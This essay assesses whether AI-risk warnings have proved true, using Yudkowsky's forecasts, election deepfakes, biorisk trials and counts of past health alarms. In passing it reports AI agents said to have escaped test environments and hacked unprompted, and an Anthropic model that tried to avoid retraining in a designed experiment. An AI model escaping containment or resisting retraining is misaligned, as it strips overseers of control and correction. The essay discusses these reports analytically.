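His remedy was to build a superhuman AI first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He wanted his allies to oppose any regulation of AI and evade any that passed. He now believes such an AI would kill everyone, so if his plan had worked, a false alarm about one technology would have hastened what he considers a worse disaster.

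### Garfinkel's cherry-picked list

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used this forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom any special weight. Garfinkel's other clear example is from 2001, when Yudkowsky expected his small team to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

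The remaining examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with little computing power making an AI that rewrote its own code. He thought it plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and both have proved essential to AI. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify his estimate at the time, a roughly 50% chance of doom.

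Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later said that he had first meant to present them as typical of Yudkowsky's career, but doubted he could defend that claim and didn't want to spend the time on a thorough count. He is honest about the selection, but the list still can't be used to estimate Yudkowsky's success rate.

One commenter compared the method to hiring an investigator to find every bad thing that Alice, a woman famous for her goodness, has ever done. The investigator will find some, but readers who expected worse should think more highly of her.

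Another commenter objected that the two clearly wrong forecasts were like essays from someone's school days. Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that few students start an organisation and devote years to a danger they expect to kill everyone within a decade. He is right to reject the comparison, and the old forecast is also very similar to Yudkowsky's current one.

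A disavowal counts for more if the forecaster understands his mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky jokes about a teenage futurist who predicted "nanowar, before 2015", and offers the excuse that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts. But *The Plan to Singularity*, which he last edited in April 2001, gives probabilities for the arrival of nanotechnology. That forecast was wrong even though it was stated as a range of probabilities.

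The best defence of Yudkowsky in the comments was that anyone who makes big claims early will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have usually claimed very little. This is a good reason to read him, but a poor one to adopt his numbers. Someone deciding what to work on needs to know whether the chance that AI kills everyone is closer to 99.99% or 50%. Preventing a different extinction, such as one from an engineered pandemic, matters in only one possible future in 10,000 if the chance is 99.99%, but in half of them if it is 50%.

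### Warnings about AI systems

Warnings about AI itself are more relevant, though many came from people who do not fear extinction. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Warning | Made in | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will use GPT-2 to deceive | 2019 | Little known misuse | False alarm |
| Fabricated media will swing elections | 2024 and 2026 | Many fakes, but no clear case of one deciding a result | False alarm so far |
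| AI will help many more people carry out biological attacks | 2023 | No significant help to novices in one trial | Undecided |
| AI will speed up the discovery of software flaws | 2018 | Recorded flaws more than doubled in a year | True, with limited harm so far |
| AI will advance much faster than sceptics expect | 2015 onwards | It did | Correct forecast |

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

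OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model cannot explain why so little happened, because two graduate students had published their own copy in August. The warning was therefore a false alarm, though it did little harm, and OpenAI had described holding the model back as an experiment. OpenAI had not predicted the end of the world, though people who mock the episode sometimes imply that it had.

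The same warning about later models has partly come true. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. OpenAI had named misleading news as a danger seven years earlier, but it was wrong about how capable a model would have to be to pose that danger.

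### Fabricated media in elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was making it worse. That month a fake recording of President Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire to stay at home. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the case stood out partly because nobody repeated the stunt. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine, and a jury acquitted him of 13 felony charges in 2025.

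In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making any of the 39 deceptive items without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Another group's list of false claims about the American election included seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI fakes.

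This is fairly good evidence, because Kapoor and Narayanan analysed every case in the collection. But the collection leaves out any fake that nobody detected, and they acknowledge that it may have many gaps. They were also judging their own prediction that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that people overestimated AI's influence on election results.

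Researchers disagree about why the predicted wave did not come. Kapoor and Narayanan think the limit is demand, because people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake is good enough for that. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The warning was a false alarm if demand is the limit, but if fear of punishment held campaigns back, the warning partly worked and could stop working when they lose that fear.

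Some of the fear about AI in elections seems to have faded by the 2026 midterms. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a research project that identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One showed a Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and repeated the warning for the midterms.

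The advertisements apparently didn't sway voters. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents faked most often, won his Senate race in Texas. One victory is weak evidence, since he might have won by more without the fakes. Republican strategists told her that campaigns are still learning how to use AI. Since 2024, the forecast that AI would flood elections with fakes has come much closer to being true, but there is still little support for the forecast that they would decide the results.

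### Biology and software

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in July 2023, at the hearing where Russell testified, that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a real laboratory, they gave help from AI models to some of 153 novices, chosen at random, and found that it made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks.

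This is much better evidence than either side's anecdotes, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect. Suppose that half of the novices would succeed at a task without AI and 60% would succeed with it. A trial with about 76 people in each group would fail to detect that improvement roughly three times in four. The models were also from mid-2025, the start of the period Amodei's warning covered. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats the newer model as having reached the company's risk threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon. That is the company's precautionary judgement, and no attack has followed, so it is still undecided whether the warning was right.

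The warning about software has proved more accurate. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws that hackers could exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

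However, a flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, and defenders can fix the ones they find. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Optimists can cite this steady rate, and pessimists can point out that it still means about 1,400 exploited flaws this year, up from fewer than 700. The figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa as writing that "swarms of autonomous AI agents" escaped their test environments last summer and carried out sophisticated hacking without anyone's instructions. Pessimists had long warned that AI systems might escape in this way. These escapes fell far short of a catastrophe, but they make it harder to dismiss their warnings as science fiction.

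### Forecasts of rapid progress

Pessimists have done best at predicting how fast AI would improve. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews warned that speculation about AI was distracting people who wanted to do good. Eleven years later he retracted this in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* and called his error extremely obvious. He had assumed that mainstream institutions would notice if something so important were coming, and had treated any argument that needed several leaps of imagination as frivolous.

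He cites forecasts that anyone can check. At the end of 2024, the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions for 2025 that proved very accurate, and their errors were mostly underestimates of AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and it is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

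Yudkowsky was much too early in 2001, but he was right to criticise a later forecast as too slow. In 2020 Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Yudkowsky thought her method was wrong and expected AI sooner, as Scott Alexander recounts in his blog essay *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 Cotra moved her midpoint from 2052 to 2040.

Matthews picked these forecasters after they had succeeded, so his list has the same weakness as Garfinkel's. It still refutes the claim that people worried about AI know nothing about where the technology is going. But predicting revenue and spending is different from predicting disaster, because a forecaster can be right about how powerful AI will become and still be wrong about whether people can control it.

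### Have the pessimists cried wolf?

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world hadn't ended. An AI safety advocate responded by asking on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. This was a weak test, because the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, most of them probably sympathetic. But the critics who made the accusation hadn't cited such a prediction either.

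The dispute is partly about what counts as a prediction. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for AI models trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, arguing that they could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level. The advocate called the threshold a mistake but not a failed prediction, because people can guard against a danger without expecting it. That is fair, but a group that sets a threshold too low still gives the public a reason to take its next threshold less seriously.

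Roose's complaint also depends on when the pessimists expected trouble. In 2023 Hinton predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years, between 2028 and 2043. The absence of a catastrophe by 2026 is consistent with his prediction, so it is evidence against people who expected the models of 2023 to cause one by now, but not against him.

Some critics thought the advocate's definition of crying wolf was too narrow. They pointed to AISafetyMemes, a Twitter account that publicised an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to avoid retraining, but left out that researchers had set up the situation. One commenter saw the omission as ordinary shortening. Another compared it to drugging John until he attacks Sally and then reporting only that John is dangerous. The second commenter was right, because the missing fact changes what readers would conclude about the model's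 behaviour in normal use.

Others thought the advocate was too cautious. They argued that hedged language will never make governments act in time, and that exaggeration hurts credibility only with technical experts. But governments ask technical experts for advice, so losing their trust could be damaging. One commenter put the chance of doom at about 90% and accepted that survival would make him look foolish, although outcomes with a 10% chance are not rare. His reasoning is sound, but it means survival would be only modest evidence against him.

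Nobody in this exchange measured whether early warnings had reduced the pessimists' credibility. Matthews came to trust them more, but he is only one journalist. The advocate conceded in early 2025 that it would be fair to say the pessimists had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years.

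## Counts of how often warnings come true

Garfinkel and Matthews both chose forecasts whose outcomes they already knew. A count of true and false warnings is better evidence than their lists only if the person counting selects the warnings without knowing their outcomes. Few people have tried this, and there seems to be no public dataset of past predictions of technological doom. The closest substitutes are two studies of warnings about health and the environment.

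### Thirty-one health scares

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University made the more careful attempt in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He studied fears about the health risks of technology that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971, taking his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. According to a review in *Resources*, the publisher's own magazine, Mazur judged that 18 of the 31 warnings were valid and 13 were not.

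That is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 74% because there are so few cases. They were not a random sample, since a warning had to cause a public row to get into Lawless's book. The method's strength is that Lawless made his list decades before Mazur graded it, so Mazur could not pick cases to suit his conclusion. The delay also mattered because the verdict on many of the cases had changed since 1977. Grades given now to warnings from the past ten years are likely to change in many cases too.

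Mazur called a warning valid if the threat to health was real, whether or not the warning came in time. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, a notice from RFF, the research institute that published his book, lists thalidomide among his cases, and *Resources* calls that alarm true. But in West Germany the alarm came only after the harm, so a high share of warnings could be valid even if few came before the harm they described.

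Mazur also looked for features that readers at the time could have used to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when the public was already worried about other hazards. The amount of publicity made no difference. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest, so a sensational headline is no reason to dismiss a warning.

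Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT shows how badly Mazur's rules can fail. She was a writer without a research post, and when *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962 her readers had recently lived through thalidomide and a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries. Her warning looked doubtful on both of Mazur's tests, yet DDT was thinning the eggshells of eagles and falcons. Mazur also found his rules by looking for patterns in 31 cases, so they need testing on new ones. If they hold up, they would be a reason to give more weight to measurements of what AI systems can do than to open letters about what they might do.

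### Fourteen ignored warnings

The second study was prompted by a gap in an earlier one, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The earlier study contains 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos, radiation, overfishing and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Agency, part of the European Union, asked an expert on each hazard to find the earliest warnings and describe what people did about them. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos from 1898.

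The preface calls these hazards "well-known", which makes them a poor sample for counting how often warnings come true. Anyone who starts from a proven hazard and searches backwards for the first warning will find only warnings that came true. The volume is good evidence that governments can ignore a credible warning for decades, but it doesn't show how many equally credible warnings in 1898 concerned things that turned out to be harmless.

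The editors looked for cases of needless precaution and invited industry representatives to send examples, but none seemed suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency named two possibilities for later study, Y2K and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea. The Agency also granted in its conclusions that "over-precaution can also be expensive". Twelve years later, the introduction to the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), described the absence of false positives from the first as an "acknowledged gap".

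### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books, including Mazur's. Hansen and Tickner then judged each case themselves, relying first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and then on journal articles.

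They counted a case as a false positive only if it met two conditions. Regulators must have acted against the suspected risk, and later science must show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976
- the warning label that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- American regulators' reluctance to allow irradiated food
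- the US Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have extra corn planted in case a fungal blight returned

The blight did return, but it did far less damage than the year before.

Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 cases, regulators had never acted. In seven, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by considering reactor accidents but not nuclear waste. In the last six, removing one risk would have created another. For example, banning nitrites in bacon would have reduced a cancer risk but made botulism more likely.

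Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their count cannot support this. They sampled complaints about false alarms, so four out of 88 is the share of complaints that met their standard, which may differ greatly from the share of warnings that prove false. They also did not count ignored warnings in the same way, since the Agency's editors and advisers had chosen those. They say that courts and cost-benefit rules make regulators slow to act on weak evidence. If so, many false alarms never lead to regulation, and the count omits them.

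Hansen and Tickner's count is much better evidence about the people who complain of false alarms than about how often warnings come true. The lists of supposed false alarms they checked included the hole in the ozone layer, acid rain, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which were real. They suspect that some of the mislabelling was deliberate, because leaked documents show companies recruiting scientists to cast doubt on hazards. An optimist who copies examples from a published list of baseless scares will probably copy some real dangers too.

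### Changing the rules

The strict definition does much of the work in producing so low a number. The table regroups the same 88 cases under looser ones.

| What counts as a false alarm | Cases | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators acted, and science is confident there was no risk | 4 | 5% |
| The above, plus alarms on which regulators never acted | 15 | 17% |
| The above, plus undecided cases | 47 | 53% |
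| Everything that Hansen and Tickner did not class as a real risk | 60 | 68% |

None of these rows gives the right answer. The first leaves out Bendectin, a morning sickness pill, because lawsuits rather than regulators drove it off the market. It also leaves out the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Both were false alarms in the ordinary sense, and parents who refused the vaccine put their children at risk even though regulators hadn't restricted it. The second row includes too much, because one of the 11 alarms without regulation concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did give many women dangerous infections.

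The undecided cases matter most because there are so many of them. It is hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". By that standard, almost no cancer alarm can be shown to be false. Their undecided cases include mobile phones, for which they wanted evidence on more than ten years of use. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization supplied that evidence in 2024 and found no link with brain cancer, even among long-term users. Yet the case might not count as a false positive, because few regulators had restricted the phones.

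In an opinion piece for Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, similarly objected that under Hansen and Tickner's definition, an alarm that campaigners are still pressing cannot count as a false positive until they persuade a regulator to act. The piece is right about the definition, but it wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner left the vaccine scare undecided.

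In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had called risks real without evidence of harm. He was responding to their *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, the journal article behind the chapter. For example, he said, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical links as proven causes. With such criteria, he wrote, even a risk that does not exist can count as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they published the whole list so that anyone could try.

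A comparison with Mazur suggests that Cox had a point. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false alarms in their table to Mazur, and they accept none of them as false. They class two, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks. If both are among Mazur's 13 false alarms, as the table suggests, reclassifying them as valid would raise his share of valid warnings from 58% to 65%. Mercury does poison people who eat enough contaminated fish, but the US Food and Drug Administration still regards monosodium glutamate as safe.

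Even the number of cases depends on how one groups the warnings. The table lists second-hand smoke three times, for lung cancer, breast cancer and hearing loss, with a different verdict each time. Counting it once, as a real danger about which people had made some doubtful claims, would give a different total.

The same thing happens when people grade forecasts of technology. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to bring enormous benefits, reported that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. Of 147 predictions, 115 were supposedly correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The writer Dan Luu checked the list the admirer had cited and put the accuracy at 7%.

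Luu also gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, which Caplan earned mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions and making very cautious ones himself. A simple success rate rewards this. Someone who denies every forecast of the end of the world will also score 100%, because no one would survive to record a wrong denial.

### Warnings that came partly true

Counting a warning as true or false also hides the size of the harm it described. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The American research programme they cite reported no known damage to most other forests. Whether the warning came true therefore depends on whether it meant that acid rain harms trees or that forests in general were dying.

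Warnings about mad cow disease are even harder to grade. British officials assured the public that beef was safe, and the human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain, so the Agency's first volume treats it as an ignored warning. But a projection published in 2000 gave a range of 63 to 136,000 deaths. The outcome fell inside that range, so the forecast was correct, but anyone who remembered only the upper figure would think it was more than 700 times too high. Hansen and Tickner list the disease as undecided.

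In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 defends old alarms by pointing to the parts of them that came true. Optimists often compare fear of AI to fear of coffee houses, mechanical looms or television, and Yann LeCun has made the comparison with coffee. algon33 replies that coffee houses did breed revolutionaries, looms did put textile workers out of work, and television did weaken people's ability to read difficult books.

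This is a fairer test than most, because algon33 took the examples that optimists use instead of looking for better ones. The loom example is strong, because weavers feared for their trade and the number of handloom cotton weavers in Britain did fall by more than nine-tenths between 1820 and 1860. The claim about television is much weaker, since algon33 gives no evidence for it.

The harms that came were mostly smaller than the ones people had predicted. algon33 admits this, and observes that people who could have warned that coffee houses would produce rebels warned instead that they would destroy society. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought they spread sedition. He gave up within days, and the coffee houses did not destroy English society. algon33 also thinks that the benefits of all these inventions outweighed the harm. The examples refute the claim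 that people who fear new technology are always wrong, but they give little support to a warning of extinction, because if such a warning comes only partly true, its main claim that everyone will die is false.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a guide for people who want to answer the charge that AI risk pessimists are doomsday prophets, includes an attempt to count much larger warnings. Will Petillo, who contributed this part, leaves out religious prophecies and considers only dooms that many relevant experts took seriously. He grades four:

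| Warning | Petillo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Population outruns food | False |
| The ozone hole | True, averted by international cooperation |
| Climate change | Probably true without action, probably mostly averted |
| Nuclear war | True, averted so far |

Petillo concludes that expert-backed dooms are usually real, and that people should assume by default that the danger from AI is real too. He says he worked from memory and included the first case partly to avoid favouring his own side. But memory is selective, and he forgot at least one well-known case. *The Limits to Growth* had expert backing of a sort, and the shortages of metals and fuel that many people feared in the 1970s have not come. Adding that case would lower his score from three out of four to three out of five.

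Petillo's verdicts are also generous. He counts nuclear war as a true warning although it has not happened, and he credits cooperation with preventing it, but nobody knows how likely nuclear war was. It would be safer to call both nuclear war and climate change undecided, which leaves one false alarm and one success. Petillo describes these as threats to human existence, but the ozone hole would probably have caused many cancers and ruined harvests without killing everyone.

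### What the counts imply about extinction

No count includes a confirmed warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it, so optimists cannot treat its absence as evidence that pessimists have repeatedly been wrong. Pessimists cannot cite Mazur's 58% either, because it is the share of warnings that involved any real threat to health. Applied to AI, it would suggest that AI probably does some harm, which few optimists deny.

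Estimating the risk of extinction from AI also requires the chance that a real danger would kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 58% chance the danger from AI is real. The risk of extinction is then about 0.06% if one real danger of this kind in 1,000 would kill everyone, and about 12% if one in five would. People who disagree about AI disagree mainly about this fraction, and neither Mazur's cases nor Hansen and Tickner's contain any information about it.

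A better count could help a little by recording how much harm each warning predicted and how much followed. It would show that the warnings about Ehrlich's famines and the swine flu pandemic were greatly exaggerated. The 1898 warnings about asbestos probably understated the harm, because the inspectors who worried about dusty factories did not know that asbestos caused a cancer that would kill hundreds of thousands of people. Such a record would show how far to discount a typical forecast of disaster and how often the harm was worse than predicted, though it would still include only disasters that left people alive to study them.

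## Whether disasters deserve more weight than successes

A pessimist can accept that nobody knows how often warnings come true and still defend a list made up mostly of disasters. The defence combines four arguments that different writers have made:

1. One disaster disproves the claim that people always handle such dangers, while one success does not prove that anything is safe.
2. Ignoring a real catastrophe costs far more than preparing for one that never comes.
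3. People learn to handle most dangers by trial and error, but nobody can learn from extinction.
4. Nobody survives to record an extinction, so history makes such events look rarer than they are.

Each argument is at least partly right or has serious defenders, but none justifies leaving out the successes when estimating how likely a disaster is.

### What one disaster proves

The first argument is sound as an existence claim, because one explosion refutes anyone who says that engineers always keep a dangerous technology under control. But this is because of the word "always", not anything special about disasters, and a single success equally refutes the claim that dangerous technologies always end badly. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who noticed that both sides of the debate over long-range forecasting also rely on a few examples,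 either old forecasts that look prescient or ones that failed. Either kind of example is enough to refute a claim of certainty, but few people make such a claim.

When the claim is about probability, a disaster can still count for more than a success. Suppose a technology is either 99% safe or 80% safe each time someone uses it. A disaster is 20 times as likely if it is 80% safe, so finding one in a randomly chosen use multiplies the odds that it is 80% safe by 20. A success is only about 1.24 times as likely if it is 99% safe, so it takes about 14 successes to cancel out one disaster.

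Pessimists are right that one success should not cancel one disaster. But a technology that is 99% safe produces about 99 successes for every disaster, seven times as many as it takes to offset it. Someone who leaves out all the successes will think the technology is dangerous whether or not it is.

### What the stakes change

When Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent in 1939, Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

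Rabi was relying on the now standard rule that one should act when the probability of a harm, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from acting. Nesse (2018) uses this rule in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why evolution left people so easily frightened. In his example, running away from a noise uses 100 calories, and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1% (100 divided by 10,000).

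Nesse concludes that 99% of these escapes will be false alarms. This is true only of noises right at the threshold. People also run from louder noises, which are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms would be lower. But he is right that a warning system can work well even if most of its warnings are false, as was also the case with the signals of banking crises.

The example also assumes that running always works. If it saves the runner half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. If it works one time in a hundred, the threshold reaches 100%, and running is never worth the effort. Someone who wants to pause AI development therefore has to estimate both how bad the catastrophe would be and how much of the danger a pause would remove.

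Higher stakes can change how we should respond to a risk without changing its probability. The danger of meeting a lion doesn't make one more likely to be in the bushes. Rabi accepted Fermi's ten percent estimate and argued only about how to respond to it.

His comparison with pneumonia also relies on a denominator, since a doctor can put the risk at ten percent only if other doctors have counted the patients who recovered. The lack of a denominator matters more when the stakes are high. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1%, people need to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%, and a list of disasters doesn't help them find out.

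The rule sets no minimum probability, which can lead to strange results. Among about eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and it is easy to imagine many dangers that unlikely. Yudkowsky rejects this use of Rabi's remark. On the If Anyone Builds It website, he and Soares say that a remote possibility isn't worth worrying about just because it could kill us. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he writes that anyone who chases a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. He adds that people who panicked at every danger with a probability of 0.01% would probably encounter dozens of such dangers.

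Yudkowsky thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is high, so he doesn't use high stakes to make up for a tiny probability. He needs arguments about AI to show that the probability is high.

He also suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said "one percent" instead, or one in 10,000, to avoid Rabi's objection. Yudkowsky admits that this may be unkind to Fermi. Still, optimists and pessimists both face this temptation. Anyone who knows the rule can work out which probability is low enough to justify doing nothing or high enough to justify a pause, and choose the one that supports the policy he already prefers.

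### When there is no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), considers dangers that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argues that trial and error cannot work against them because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

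A serious objection to the way optimists use the historical record is that it can hide the risk of a technology's first use. Suppose one new technology in ten fails disastrously on first use, and engineers then fix the fault for good. After people have used ten such technologies 100 times each, the record should contain about one disaster in 1,000 uses. That looks like a risk of 0.1%, but the risk on first use was 10%. If the first failure of a superhuman AI would kill everyone, only the 10% figure is relevant.

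However, Bostrom's argument also weakens the pessimists' list. He groups Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, with car accidents, the world wars and the plague. He writes that humanity has met such disasters many times and has learned to manage them by trial and error. He considers even the worst of them "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole. Thalidomide and the 2008 crash belong in the same group. If recovering from such disasters is weak evidence that people could handle an existential risk, the disasters are also weak evidence that an existential catastrophe will occur.

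How people behaved before a first failure is more relevant, because they had no earlier disaster of that kind to learn from. But a fair test would have to include first attempts that went well, and Bostrom describes one. He calls the first atomic explosion, in 1945, the first man-made existential risk, because some people had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not safely find out by trying, so they did the calculations beforehand and correctly concluded that it would not. Pessimists can reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares do about Fermi's reactor, that nobody understands AI as well as those physicists understood nuclear reactions.

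The lack of a second chance also doesn't show which dangers are real. Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability and mainly as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down, and fourth was badly programmed superintelligence. Extinction would be equally final in all four cases, so its finality is no reason to worry more about AI than about a simulation being shut down.

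When applied to AI, the argument also depends on the first serious failure being fatal, which optimists dispute. Many of them expect smaller failures to come first and give developers time to learn. Pessimists doubt that fixes for weak systems would still work on a much stronger one. Whether the ordinary record of trial and error applies to AI depends on who is right, and more examples of past disasters cannot settle that because the disagreement is about how AI systems behave.

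### Whether survivors can trust the record

Unlike past floods and wars, an event that killed everyone would leave nobody to find evidence of it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history misleading and leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could survive to observe.

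Their simplest example is an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period. If it happens, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 imaginary planets and adds 1,000 safer ones, where the chance of an eruption is 10%.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, everyone dies | 450 | 90 |

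People survive on 550 of the dangerous planets, and only 50 of those have had an eruption. Survivors would therefore estimate the chance of an eruption at about 9%, although the real chance was 50%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the real probability is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate. The gap grows as the eruptions become deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

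*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this idea to answer Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. The author replies that nobody would be around to notice a correct prediction, so "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. Survivors on dangerous planets do see fewer eruptions than such planets have on average. But surviving is also evidence that a planet is not dangerous, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

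The table can be used to check this. Suppose a survivor does not know which kind of planet she lives on, and she finds no eruption in its past. There are 500 dangerous planets and 900 safer ones with that record, so the odds are 1.8 to 1 that hers is safer. Those numbers would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone. If she does find an eruption, the numbers are 50 and 10, so the odds are 5 to 1 that her planet is dangerous. If eruptions were harmless, the numbers would be 500 and 100, and the odds would still be 5 to 1. The deadliness of eruptions therefore should not change what she concludes from either record.

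Thomas explains the reason with an example in which Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads, and his dog sometimes barks when it does. If the dog never barks, there were probably fewer heads than usual. But once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once people have counted past eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from having survived.

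It may seem important that Jacob would still be there if the dog had barked, so Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. He argues that she can take the Earth's record at face value. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything she knows about its history. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change anyone's estimate of the risk from volcanoes.

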